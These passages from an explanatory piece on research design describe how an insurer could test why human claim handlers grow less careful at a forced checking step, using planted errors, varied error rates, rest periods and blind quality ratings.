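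A test for habit should not rely only on changing the stakes, since even well-practiced participants in Rafei and colleagues' study mostly withheld the response once the outcome was worthless. Swapping the buttons in a few planted cases would provide a second check.

**Raising the share of wrong advice.** People find errors more easily when errors are common, so any improvement after the share rises could come from better searching rather than a new judgment about whether the effort is worthwhile. To reduce this problem, the insurer could tell one group that it will plant errors in one claim in 20 and tell another group one in five, then score only the first few claims, before either group has much experience of the new rate. Both groups would know they were being tested, so that knowledge could not explain a difference between them.

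**Inserting a rest.** The handlers should keep working for two weeks without the step before it is reintroduced, because a holiday would also relieve tiredness. Recovery may be incomplete even if habituation is the whole cause. In the theory that Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues favor, part of the decline wears off with time, but another part is tied to the setting and returns when the person returns to it. The double wedge has no group that stops using the step and then resumes, so the insurer would have to add one.

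Because the software forces every handler to complete the step, the insurer has to look at the quality of the responses rather than the completion rate. It could ask experienced handlers to rate a sample of responses without knowing who wrote each one or when. Identical answers may be correct for routine claims, so the sample should include planted cases in which the usual answer is wrong. For example, a handler who writes "papers in order" about a file with a missing invoice has not checked the file properly, however long the answer took.
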